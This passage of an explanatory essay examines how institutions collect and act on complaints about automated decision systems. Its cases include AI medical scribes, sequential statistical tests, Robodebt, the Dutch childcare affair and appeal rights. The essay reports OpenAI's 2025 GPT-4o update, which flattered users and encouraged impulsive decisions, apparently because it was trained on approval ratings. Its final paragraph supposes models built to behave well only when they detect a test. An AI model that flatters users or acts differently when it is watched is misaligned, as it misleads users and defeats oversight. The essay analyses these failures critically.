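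They also asked two clinicians to judge samples of the results without knowing what the models had decided. The clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 sampled errors that the models had kept, but they also upheld all 13 that the models had rated important and then rejected. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them. The researchers would have missed this problem if they had sampled only the errors that the models kept. The benefits office should likewise reread some of the reports it set aside, not just those it kept.

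The number of clusters was not very stable either. The audit's 618 errors formed 17 clusters, with 55 errors left over. Running the same program from different random starting points gave between 17 and 21 clusters, and changing its settings gave as many as 54. One cluster of 11 errors came from a single consultation. The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as fitted. Several searches had found the same mistake, so the 11 errors amounted to about two distinct ones. This is the same problem as the sleep specialist's, but here the repeated reports came from software.

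Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in persuading hospitals to evaluate more. However, they used none of their own products in the audit, and they published their prompts and results.

### What silence means

In one of the two scribe studies, UCSF physicians commented on 0.93% of encounters. In the other, an audit found errors in 31.3% of notes. If the same share of UCSF's notes had errors, that would be about 15,700 notes, and physicians would have commented on at most 3% of them.

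But this calculation assumes the two sets of notes were alike, which nobody has shown. The UCSF notes came from real appointments and one known product, whereas Fox and colleagues don't name the products they tested. The audited scribes also had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a patient's name or sex that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding invented identities and dates, the audit's rate falls to 24.8%. Above all, the studies count different things, since the UCSF figure depends on whether a busy physician types a comment and the audit's figure depends on how strictly a model reviews a note.

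The studies do agree on the largest cluster, which was medication at UCSF and allergies and medication lists in the audit (111 of the 618 errors). This gives a hospital a modest reason to check medication first, but it doesn't show how often the medication is wrong.

The silence of the other 415 physicians at UCSF also doesn't show that their notes were fine. As Dai and colleagues point out, a physician may simply correct an error and move on. In the benefits office, suppose the model wrongly refuses benefits to 30 people for the same reason, and each of them has a 2% chance of sending a report. The chance that the office receives no reports from them is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%.

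### Testing whether a group reports more than its share

Clustering sorts reports by what they describe. An institution may also want to know who sends them, because a fault in the model could fall mostly on one group of people. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, devised a test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports, p, with its share of everyone who could have been affected, q. The institution chooses a factor β, such as 1.5, and tests two hypotheses against each other:

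H₀: p < βq

H₁: p > βq

If the evidence favours H₁ strongly enough, the group is over-represented among the reports by a factor of more than β.

That alone doesn't mean that the group suffers more harm, because its members may just be readier to complain. The number of reports per member of a group equals the amount of harm per member multiplied by the number of reports per case of harm. By Bayes' rule, p/q is the group's reports per member divided by the average for the whole population. So if the group sends at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the population does, then

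relative risk ≥ β/b,

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate.

Suppose people with irregular earnings make up 10% of the benefits office's applicants but sent 20 of the 80 reports, or 25%. With only 80 reports, some of that difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the group's share of reports starts at about 16%, so the group is over-represented by a factor of at least 16/10, or 1.6. If its members over-report by a factor of at most 1.25, the model wrongly refuses them at least 1.6/1.25, or 1.28, times as often as applicants in general. Since the model wrongly refuses 1.5% of all applicants, it wrongly refuses at least 38 of the 2,000 applicants in this group, rather than the 30 expected at the average rate.

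The weak point is the assumed 1.25, which the office can't check from the reports. If the group over-reports by a factor of 1.6 or more, the bound drops to 1 or lower and the office has learned nothing about risk. Over-reporting on that scale could easily happen if an adviser for shift workers has been helping clients fill in the form. It could also happen if members of the group send many mistaken reports, because the calculation counts those as well. The interval also treats the 20 reports as independent, which they would not be if several concerned the same refusal.

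The choice of q also affects what the comparison measures. If people with irregular earnings make up 10% of applicants, 20% of refusals and 25% of reports, their share of reports is 2.5 times their share of applicants but only 1.25 times their share of refusals. The model might be refusing them too often without being any more likely to be wrong about a given refusal.

The office must also choose its groups before looking at the reports it will use to test them. If a staff member thought of irregular earnings only because so many of the first 80 reports mentioned them, those 80 reports can't fairly test the idea. She should test it on reports that arrive later. Clustering is a good way to suggest groups for such a test, provided the office can also tell from its files how many applicants belong to each group.

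### Checking the reports every month

The interval in that example is valid only if the office decided in advance to look once, after 80 reports. In practice, it would look every month. Each look has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If twelve monthly looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be up to 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The true figure is lower because each month's total includes the reports from earlier months, but it is still well above 5%. An office that kept checking this way indefinitely would almost certainly raise a false alarm.

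A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, no matter how often the results are checked. One version that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The office starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the group sends no more than 10% of reports. Each report from the group multiplies the office's money by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 10%, the office gains nothing on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. It may still get lucky, but the chance that its money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. After 20 reports from the group and 60 from other people, the office has about £675 and can reject the claim.

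In general, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + λ(1 − βq), and any other report multiplies it by 1 − λβq. Here λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The example keeps both β and λ at 1, but the real test adjusts λ after every report so that the money grows faster when the claim is false.

To test β = 1.6, the office bets against the claim that the group sends no more than 16% of reports. The multipliers become 1.84 and 0.84, and after the same 80 reports the office has less than £6. So the sequential test confirms that the group is over-represented but doesn't yet support a factor of 1.6. A test that lets the office check the results at any time needs more reports than one that allows a single check. The office can either wait for more reports or commit in advance to checking only once.

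Testing many groups also creates more chances of a false alarm, so Dai and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of groups. With 30 groups, the office would need £600 instead of £20 to raise the alarm, and its £675 would still be enough. They also offer a simpler test that counts the group's reports and raises the alarm when the count passes a rising threshold. With one group and the same 5% limit, that threshold would be about 25 after 80 reports, so the office's count of 20 would not reach it. In their experiments, too, the betting test was usually faster.

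### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They fed in the reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. Because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, the result shows how quickly the test can find the group most affected by a suspected harm, but it is little evidence that the test can discover a harm nobody suspects.

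They had no reports about mortgages, so they simulated them from applications to three large US lenders in 2019. They counted a harm whenever a lender refused an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, which doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one simulation, the refused applicants in the best financial health were the most likely to report, while in another it was those in the worst financial health.

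With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports when the healthiest applicants reported most, and the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.70. When the least healthy reported most, it needed 403 reports and the relative risk was 1.65, so misleading reports led the test to flag a group sooner. Raising β to 1.8 increased the averages to roughly 16,400 and 4,600 reports, far more than most benefits offices would ever receive. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later.

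A faster but only approximately valid version of the test did worse. When β was 1.6 and the least healthy applicants reported most, the first group it flagged did send too many reports, but its average relative risk was just 1.05, barely above the norm. The bound guaranteed a relative risk of only about 0.6 (1.6/2.7), because one group in that simulation over-reported by a factor of 2.7.

### When the people with the most to report stay silent

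Over-reporting can cause a false alarm, but under-reporting can hide a serious harm completely. Suppose 4,000 of the benefits office's 20,000 applicants read the local language poorly, and the model wrongly refuses 200 of them and 100 of everyone else. If 5% of the 200 and 40% of the 100 send a report, the office receives 10 reports from poor readers and 40 from other people. Poor readers make up 20% of applicants and send 20% of the reports, so the test finds nothing unusual. Yet they are wrongly refused at more than three times the average rate. If the office prioritizes the problems it hears about most, it will focus on the people it already treats better.

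Research on city services suggests that such differences in reporting are common. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied more than 100,000 reports of problems such as fallen trees to New York's parks department, and more than 900,000 reports to departments in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster where incomes were higher and where more residents were white or had been to college. A city that sends out crews in the order reports arrive will therefore reach a fallen tree in downtown Manhattan sooner than a similar one in Queens.

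It is hard to measure how readily people report problems, because a neighbourhood with few reports may simply have few fallen trees. Liu and colleagues therefore use repeat reports. Once a first report shows that a tree is down, they look at how often people report it again before the city deals with it. If ten fallen trees attract 20 repeat reports over a combined 100 days, people report at a rate of 0.2 a day. If that rate is steady, a tree lies there for an average of five days before anyone reports it. The researchers checked the method against storms, where they knew roughly when the trees had come down.

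This way of correcting for under-reporting doesn't transfer well to benefits. Hundreds of people may walk past a fallen tree, but usually only the applicant and perhaps a relative or adviser know about a wrongful refusal. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) applies a similar correction to floods. It uses reports from New York after Hurricane Ida and models whether a street flooded separately from whether anyone reported it. Because floods spread to neighbouring areas, a district with no reports has probably flooded if several around it have reported flooding. This inference doesn't work for wrongful refusals, which don't spread from one area to the next.

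Comparing a group with itself over time is more practical. If poor readers have always sent few reports but send three times as many in the month after a model update, the office has good reason to investigate, even though it still doesn't know how many poor readers stay silent. The position paper by Dai and colleagues describes a similar analysis of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. They could not establish what caused it or how many users it involved.

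The most dependable way to correct for bias in reports is to use checks that don't rely on them. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million residents' reports in New York with about a million ratings from city inspections. It leaves out inspections prompted by reports, since those would reproduce the bias. According to *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a later paper on the city's complaint system, the combined data showed that higher-income neighbourhoods report problems at consistently higher rates.

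Calling refused applicants at random would do the same for the benefits office, as long as it sampled poor readers separately from everyone else. If 800 of the 2,000 refusals went to poor readers, then 25% of those 800 were wrong, compared with about 8% of the rest. By calling 100 people from each group, the office could expect to find about 25 mistakes among poor readers and 8 among the others, a difference that the reports did not show. It would need interpreters for some calls.

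## From reports to changes in the system

Suppose the benefits office makes those calls and finds that a quarter of its refusals of people who read poorly are wrong. Somebody then has to decide that a quarter is too many, stop the model from refusing such people while staff look for the cause, and reopen the old cases. If nobody is responsible for this, the office may well report the finding and change nothing.

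### Agreeing on the response beforehand

The benefits office should put its commitment to act on ten similar reports in writing, because acting on a finding usually costs somebody money or embarrassment. That person will find it easier to doubt fresh evidence than to go back on a rule she signed a year ago. The full rule might look like this:

| What happens | Who acts | What she does | Deadline |
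|---|---|---|---|
| One report that a letter contained another applicant's details | Data protection officer | Stops all letters of that type | Same day |
| Ten reports that point to the same cause | Head of claims | Has staff recheck 50 random refusals of that kind | 15 working days |
| Staff find 15 or more mistakes among the 50 | Head of claims | Stops the model from refusing such cases and gives them to caseworkers | Next working day |
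| Developers repair the fault | Head of claims | Has staff recheck all earlier refusals of that kind and writes to everyone who reported one | Three months |

The office can calculate how often the third row would apply. About 15% of all its refusals are wrong, so even if the reports have uncovered nothing unusual, 50 random refusals should contain seven or eight mistakes. The chance of finding 15 or more would then be about 0.5%, so the office would rarely pause the model for no reason. If 40% of the refusals in question are wrong, the check leads to a pause about 95% of the time. But if 25% are wrong, as is the case for poor readers, it leads to a pause only about a quarter of the time. If the office finds this unacceptable, it can lower the threshold or recheck more files.

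The head of claims needs the power to pause the model herself. If she has to ask the finance director, he controls the decision. She also needs caseworkers who can decide claims without the model. If 400 of the 2,000 yearly refusals are of the kind in question, a pause gives them about 33 extra files a month, which they can probably manage. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against 40 algorithms, found that officials sometimes lacked such staff. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed eligibility for care, the states scrambled to train human assessors.

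A deadline is of little use unless something happens when the office misses it. The pause could, for example, begin automatically if staff haven't finished the recheck after 15 working days, so that delay no longer favours leaving the model as it is.

The office can't answer the people who reported unless it knows what it did about each report. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, 2023) describes a simple way to record this. In each entry, developers write down whom they asked and why, what that person said, which changes they considered in response, and what effect the changes had. The log also describes the system before and after, so that an auditor can connect each comment to a specific change. The developers Barker's team interviewed liked the idea but worried about storing sensitive comments and about the work involved.

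### Repairs to a medical scribe

Canvas Medical, an American company that makes medical records software, has published an unusually detailed account of how it used comments to make repairs. Its AI scribe, Hyperscribe, writes structured entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, into patients' records. Clinicians sent in 107 free-text comments about it between September and December 2025. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company linked each comment to an internal investigation and sorted the outcomes into categories. One category, "customer education", covers cases in which the system worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else.

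| Subject of the comments | Comments | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan | 42 | 2 improvements, 2 customisation requests, 2 customer education |
| Controls for the recording | 22 | 3 improvements, 2 feature requests |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 customer education, 2 customisation requests |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 | 1 improvement |
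| Praise | 26 | None needed |

About 80 comments described a problem, but the published outcomes add up to only 19. The company may not have ignored the rest, since one repair can settle many complaints, but nobody outside it can trace what happened to each comment. The most common outcome was "customer education", with seven of the 19. That is sometimes the right response, but it is also a convenient way to close a complaint, so an institution that uses such a category should have a sample of those cases reviewed by someone other than the person who closed them.

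The best-documented repair concerned statements attributed to the wrong person. One clinician wrote that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. The software logs every step from the recording to the finished entry, so engineers could trace the error to vague instructions for telling speakers apart. They rewrote those instructions and switched to a speech-recognition service that identified speakers better. Only two later comments mentioned the problem.

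Shah and colleagues also point to a fall in the share of all comments that reported errors, from 78.6% in September to 30% in December, and a rise in the share containing praise, from 14.3% to 45%. They don't give monthly totals, but those percentages would fit error reports in 11 of 14 comments in September and 6 of 20 in December. With numbers that small, a few annoyed clinicians who stopped using the product or stopped commenting could account for much of the change.

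The company's own experiments also make it harder to credit the feedback for Hyperscribe's improvement. Engineers tested seven versions on 823 cases, scoring the notes against criteria written by clinicians. The original version had a median score of 84.0%. Three rounds of changes to the instructions and data formats left the median between 83.3% and 83.9%. It rose to 94.7% when the company switched to newer language models from other companies, so most of the measured improvement came from those models. The comments did lead to repairs that this test couldn't measure, such as fixing a pause button that had trapped the user.

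Most of the conditions for change were in place at Canvas Medical. The people who read the comments could alter the product, and the complaints came from its customers. The patients, whose records would contain any errors, were not part of the feedback channel. The company funded the study and employs several of the paper's authors.

### OpenAI's rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

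OpenAI could act this fast because it controlled the model and still had a working earlier version. It could also have acted before the launch, when some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule about how much weight to give a tester's unease. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

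User ratings had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, which written complaints helped expose. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them. An institution that optimises a system for approval shouldn't rely on approval to judge whether the system works.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if its metrics are good, but the promise doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Dai and colleagues contrast the episode with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions over several weeks. These accounts did not lead to a similarly quick and public response. Dai and colleagues suggest that the problem was harder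 to fix, since many cases had begun before the April update and a rollback would not have resolved them. They also suspect that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than thousands of posts about one fault.

### A warning about vaccines

The American vaccine reporting system, by contrast, already has a rule that an unusual number of reports leads to an investigation. The public agencies that run it also don't sell the vaccines.

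Doctors were the first to warn of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in published case reports. Dai and colleagues note that these gave the impression of a general problem. Later analysis of the collected reports established that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. In June 2021, the Food and Drug Administration added a warning about heart inflammation to the information sheets for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and both vaccines remained in use.

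The response was therefore much milder than a rollback, and more suitable, because withdrawing the vaccines would have left people exposed to the disease. A benefits office that can only carry on or switch off the whole model will find it hard to act on anything short of a disaster. It's better to have smaller responses available, such as pausing the model for one kind of case.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services received many complaints about its automated debt system, known as Robodebt, but kept using it for years. The system, launched in July 2016, compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with past figures from their employers, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. When it lacked detailed figures, it spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000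 in six months of work and then properly claimed benefits for six months without work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even those when she earned nothing. The department would then tell her she owed it money.

Before this, staff had investigated each suspected overpayment. Now recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips up to seven years old, according to Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*. Debt notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019.

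Even earlier, in 2014, an assistant director in the department objected that officials were putting the proposal forward without testing it, according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. After the launch, complaints rose so sharply that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent body, opened an investigation.

The process failed at the next step. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman identified several flaws but did not say that averaging incomes was unlawful, and the government then cited the report to defend the scheme, as InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023) recounts. The Ombudsman depended on officials for information, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced a finding that a senior official, Serena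 Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission did not refer her to prosecutors, because it judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the former minister Christian Porter had misled the public about the rate of complaints. It also concluded that if he had promptly asked his department for advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017, the scheme would probably have ended (The New Daily, 2023). *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* (Osborne) reports that deaths that people linked to the scheme may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but did not lead either department to review the scheme as a whole. A Federal Court ruling ended the scheme in late 2019.

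Robodebt lacked a link between a body that received the complaints and someone with both the power to stop the scheme and a duty to examine it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers set up ways to review and answer feedback from frontline staff, and that senior officials hear about tribunal rulings that raise wider legal issues. It also proposed a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. None would give the Ombudsman or the new auditor the power to suspend a system. They would probably learn about a similar scheme sooner and have better information, but they would still have to persuade a minister to stop it.

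### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often in full and over small mistakes in the paperwork. A risk-scoring model helped choose whom to investigate. (This was separate from SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, which a court halted in 2020.)

In 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped. He said the authority had treated them too harshly and should compensate them. In the same year a legal adviser inside the authority reached a similar conclusion in a memo, which only became public in 2020. The authority could have acted on either document, but no rule required it to act or to explain by a certain date why it wouldn't. The government resigned over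 the affair in January 2021. It later paid €30,000 each to families it had falsely accused, as Johnson and colleagues note.

The two affairs suggest different safeguards. In Australia, an investigator missed the central fault, partly because he did not get honest answers, so stronger powers to obtain information might have helped. The Dutch Ombudsman had enough information, so requiring the government to respond to his report within, say, three months and defend its response in parliament would have been more useful than another investigation.

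### What ended other systems

By the time Johnson and colleagues studied their 40 algorithms, the institutions running them had abandoned 24 in at least one place. Most did so by choice, but often only after public criticism. Oregon's human services department had run a pilot project to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator immediately began asking questions, and the department decided to stop two weeks after the story. Zoom users had complained on social media that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company didn't reply until one post went viral.

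Courts could overrule an unwilling institution, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. In Arkansas, a judge ordered the state in May 2018 to stop using a similar algorithm. The agency refused, and complied later that year only after the judge found it in contempt, according to Scientific American.

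Consumer products were taken out of use faster than systems that governments and other organisations used to make decisions about people. A chatbot's users know that it exists, can post its answers online and can stop using it. People refused benefits by an automated system often don't know that it exists, can't post its output and can't opt out, so a public office needs a formal rule for acting on complaints more than a chatbot company does.

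The study can't show how likely a campaign is to succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases they could reconstruct from public documents, which favours those that journalists and courts had taken up. An algorithm that an institution quietly dropped after a good internal report would be unlikely to appear in their collection. They also had to infer institutions' motives from public statements, which few institutions made.

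Most institutions that stopped using an algorithm left its past decisions in place. Employers, for example, did not reread the applications their software had rejected. There were exceptions, such as the British exam boards that withdrew every grade an algorithm had set and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people received a total of $460,000, but hundreds of others whose care the same algorithm had cut got nothing. The benefits office's rule includes rechecking old refusals because repairing the model only helps people who apply later. Products that some institutions abandon also stay in use elsewhere. The police forecasting company PredPol lost contracts in some cities, changed its name and kept its customers in others.

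### Experiments outside AI

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the feedback. Researchers have better evidence on that question from banking and health care, though none of it concerns AI.

In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing the mortgage complaints it received. Comparing the same banks before and after, Dou and Roh found in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* that mortgage applications fell more at banks that had drawn more complaints. The effect was stronger where banks faced more competition. Publication thus gave banks a reason to treat customers better even if no regulator acted on the complaints, but this depended on customers being able to go elsewhere. A benefits office has no competitors, and it would save money if its published complaints discouraged people from applying.

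Two randomised trials in Uganda tested whether people who can't easily go elsewhere can improve a public service by monitoring it. The first, *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009), covered 50 rural clinics. In half of the communities, local organisations showed residents a report card on their clinic, then brought residents and staff together to agree on a plan to improve it. After a year, outpatient visits were about 20% higher than in the other communities, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower.

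Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, tested a programme closely modelled on the first one at 376 clinics. Treatment and patient satisfaction improved slightly. They found no effect on clinic use or child deaths, and no evidence that residents monitored staff more closely.

The second trial should carry more weight in judging whether such programmes generally work, because it was more than seven times as large. The first may have overestimated the effect by chance, as small trials with striking results often do. Both results could also be right for their time, because child mortality in Uganda fell a good deal between the trials, which left less room for better staff behaviour to reduce it further.

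A follow-up to the first trial suggests that feedback is more effective when people know how the service is performing. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) compared the original programme with a cheaper one that held the meetings but left out the information about the clinic's performance. The original programme's benefits lasted, while the cheaper one had no measurable effect on care or health. Residents without the information tended to ask for things that only higher authorities could provide, such as more funding, whereas those who had it concentrated on problems that the staff at the meeting could solve, such as absences.

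If this explanation is right, the effect of complaints depends heavily on who receives them. Caseworkers who meet refused applicants every month can write clearer letters and answer the phone more often, and the applicants may well be more satisfied. But if only the developer can change how the model counts two wage payments in one month, the wrongful refusals will continue until the developer, or someone with authority over the developer, is held accountable for them.

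## Appeals against single decisions

An applicant whom the benefits office wrongly refused has to appeal to get her own case corrected. She needs the correction soon, preferably before her rent is due, and can't wait for a developer to change how the model counts wages. Even if she wins, the model may keep making the same mistake with other people.

### From the letter to the remedy

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways an appeal can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence to check it against. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or find a forum that has no clear standards. They may also win the appeal but see nothing corrected.

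Suppose the office refused a shift worker because the model counted two wage payments in March as a doubled income. She first needs a letter telling her that she has been refused, that she may appeal, and by what date. Many people don't know they can appeal. The health policy organisation KFF surveyed Americans with health insurance in 2023 and found that only 40% believed they had a legal right to take an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% weren't sure (*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026).

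She also needs reasons that she can check. "Your income in March was £2,400 and the limit is £1,500" is more useful to her than "Your income is too high", because she can compare the figure with the £1,200 she knows she earns each month. With the letter, or soon after it, the office should send her the data that the model used, the score it produced and the threshold.

The shift worker then has to make her case. She may need only two payslips and a phone call, but many appeals are harder, and people often need help with them. Karusala, Gajos and colleagues studied how people contest refusals in land-ownership services in rural South India and affordable housing in the north-eastern United States, where officials did not yet use algorithms. According to Harvard's engineering school, social workers, lawyers and charities did much to help people through the process. The researchers want algorithmic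 systems to put applicants in touch with such helpers from the start, and want the helpers to know how the decisions are made. They also want systems to request more information in borderline cases before refusing anyone. The shift worker would not have needed to appeal if the office had asked about her March wages.

The reviewer should be someone other than the person who refused the claim, with the power to change the result and written rules for doing so. It also helps if the institution knows an outsider will review its refusals. In Medicare Advantage, which provides public health insurance to many older Americans through private plans, a plan that upholds its own refusal on appeal must send the case to an independent body, whether or not the patient asks. US government inspectors have suggested that this makes the plans review their refusals more carefully, according to KFF's *Prior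 Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

The office must also decide whether to pay the applicant while she waits for her appeal. If the decision stops an existing benefit, the office can keep paying it until the appeal is over. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the office could offer her an advance. She would have to repay it if she lost, though, and someone who is already short of money may reasonably turn that down. A quick review would probably help her more.

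If the applicant wins her appeal, the remedy should include the money she would have received since she applied. The office should also correct the income in her file, or the model may reject her application again next year for the same reason. The reviewer should record why the refusal was wrong and tell whoever looks for patterns across complaints.

### Contesting a refusal and doing better next time

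Institutions often give refused applicants advice on how to succeed in future. Researchers call this recourse and distinguish it from contestability, the ability to challenge the decision already made. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as looking forward and contestability as looking back. A job applicant rejected by a screening system might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can then look for an internship, but the advice doesn't help her show that the system misread her CV.

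Recourse identifies what the person should change about herself, assuming the decision was correct, while an appeal examines whether the institution got it wrong. Confusing the two can do harm. If the benefits office tells the shift worker that she would qualify with a lower income, she may turn down shifts to get a benefit she was already owed. If the office offers only this kind of advice, it will never find out that its figure for her income was wrong.

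### When an explanation gives no grounds for appeal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that someone who understands why a model refused her usually still can't see what is wrong with the refusal. They begin by defining what a wrong decision is.

Let x stand for the true facts about an applicant, and p(x) for the true probability that someone with those facts is eligible. The office picks a threshold τ and intends to refuse people whose probability is τ or lower. But it doesn't know x or p. It has only the facts in its file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂, so in practice it refuses when

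p̂(x̃) ≤ τ.

Suppose τ is 0.4. The model gives the shift worker a probability of 0.3 because her file shows twice her real income. With the right figure, the true probability is 0.7, so the office has broken its own rule by refusing her. Freiesleben and colleagues call this refusal epistemically contestable. Another applicant has an accurate file and a true probability of 0.3. Three in ten people like her are eligible, and she is one of them. The office followed its rule but still refused an eligible person, which makes her refusal normatively contestable. She has the stronger claim, because the office's purpose is to pay eligible people, not to apply thresholds.

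An explanation of a model's decision may not show whether the decision was wrong. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, tells a person what change in the inputs would have changed the result. For example, a benefits office might tell a rejected applicant that she would have been accepted if she had earned £200 more. If the benefit is meant for people on low incomes, earning more should not make her eligible, so the model must be wrong about someone. But it may be wrong to accept the better-paid person and right to refuse the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues show that other popular explanation methods have the same problem. Combined with common sense, these explanations can reveal that the model makes errors about the applicant or people similar to her. That is a good reason to review her case, but not enough to overturn the decision.

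They identify three kinds of evidence that should be enough by the institution's own standards. One is evidence of an error in the file that, once corrected, would change the decision, such as the shift worker's payslips. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find such errors. Seeing the figure of £2,400 helps the shift worker because she can recognise it as wrong without knowing anything about the model.

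An appeal can also rest on decisive evidence that the model did not use. For example, an applicant may have a letter from her former employer confirming that a payment was a refund of expenses. If the model has no input for expenses, the letter should decide the case even if the model's data are accurate and its estimate is reasonable.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If the office refused an applicant but could have built ten such models, six of which would have accepted her, the refusal depended on which model it happened to pick. Freiesleben and colleagues think that a refusal like this is indefensible. It's less obvious that the office should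 pay her, because equally good models tend to disagree about people near the threshold, many of whom aren't eligible. Having a caseworker decide the claim from scratch seems a better response. Although an applicant can find her own payslips, she can't check for this kind of disagreement herself, because only the office, or somebody else with its data, can train the other nine models.

None of the three kinds of evidence challenges the office's aims or threshold. A reviewer of single cases can't settle a complaint that the 0.4 threshold is too strict, or that no model should decide benefit claims.

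### Testing a decision with changed inputs

Institutions normally choose which counterfactual to show. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model instead, and Stewart has worked out a similar idea, called counterfactual interrogation, in more detail. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a copy of the model that made it, enter altered versions of her own data up to 50 times, and see how the score changes. She would not see the model's internal workings.

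The shift worker might enter the same total wages as one payment a month instead of two close together. If her score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, she has shown that it depends on the dates she was paid. Stewart's own example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 where the threshold is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

Under this scheme, a person would have grounds for appeal if a change moved her across the threshold or shifted her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold. She would also have grounds if at least three changes all fit a known pattern of discrimination. None of these would reverse the decision automatically, but the institution would have to justify the difference. It might be able to do so, for example, with a graduation date, which could matter for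 a job that requires recent training.

The cap of 50 is meant to stop people from mapping the model and gaming it. For systems that detect fraud, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives. He also expects some institutions to cheat. They could program a model to behave well whenever it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Regulators would need to run surprise checks using changes the institution hadn't anticipated.

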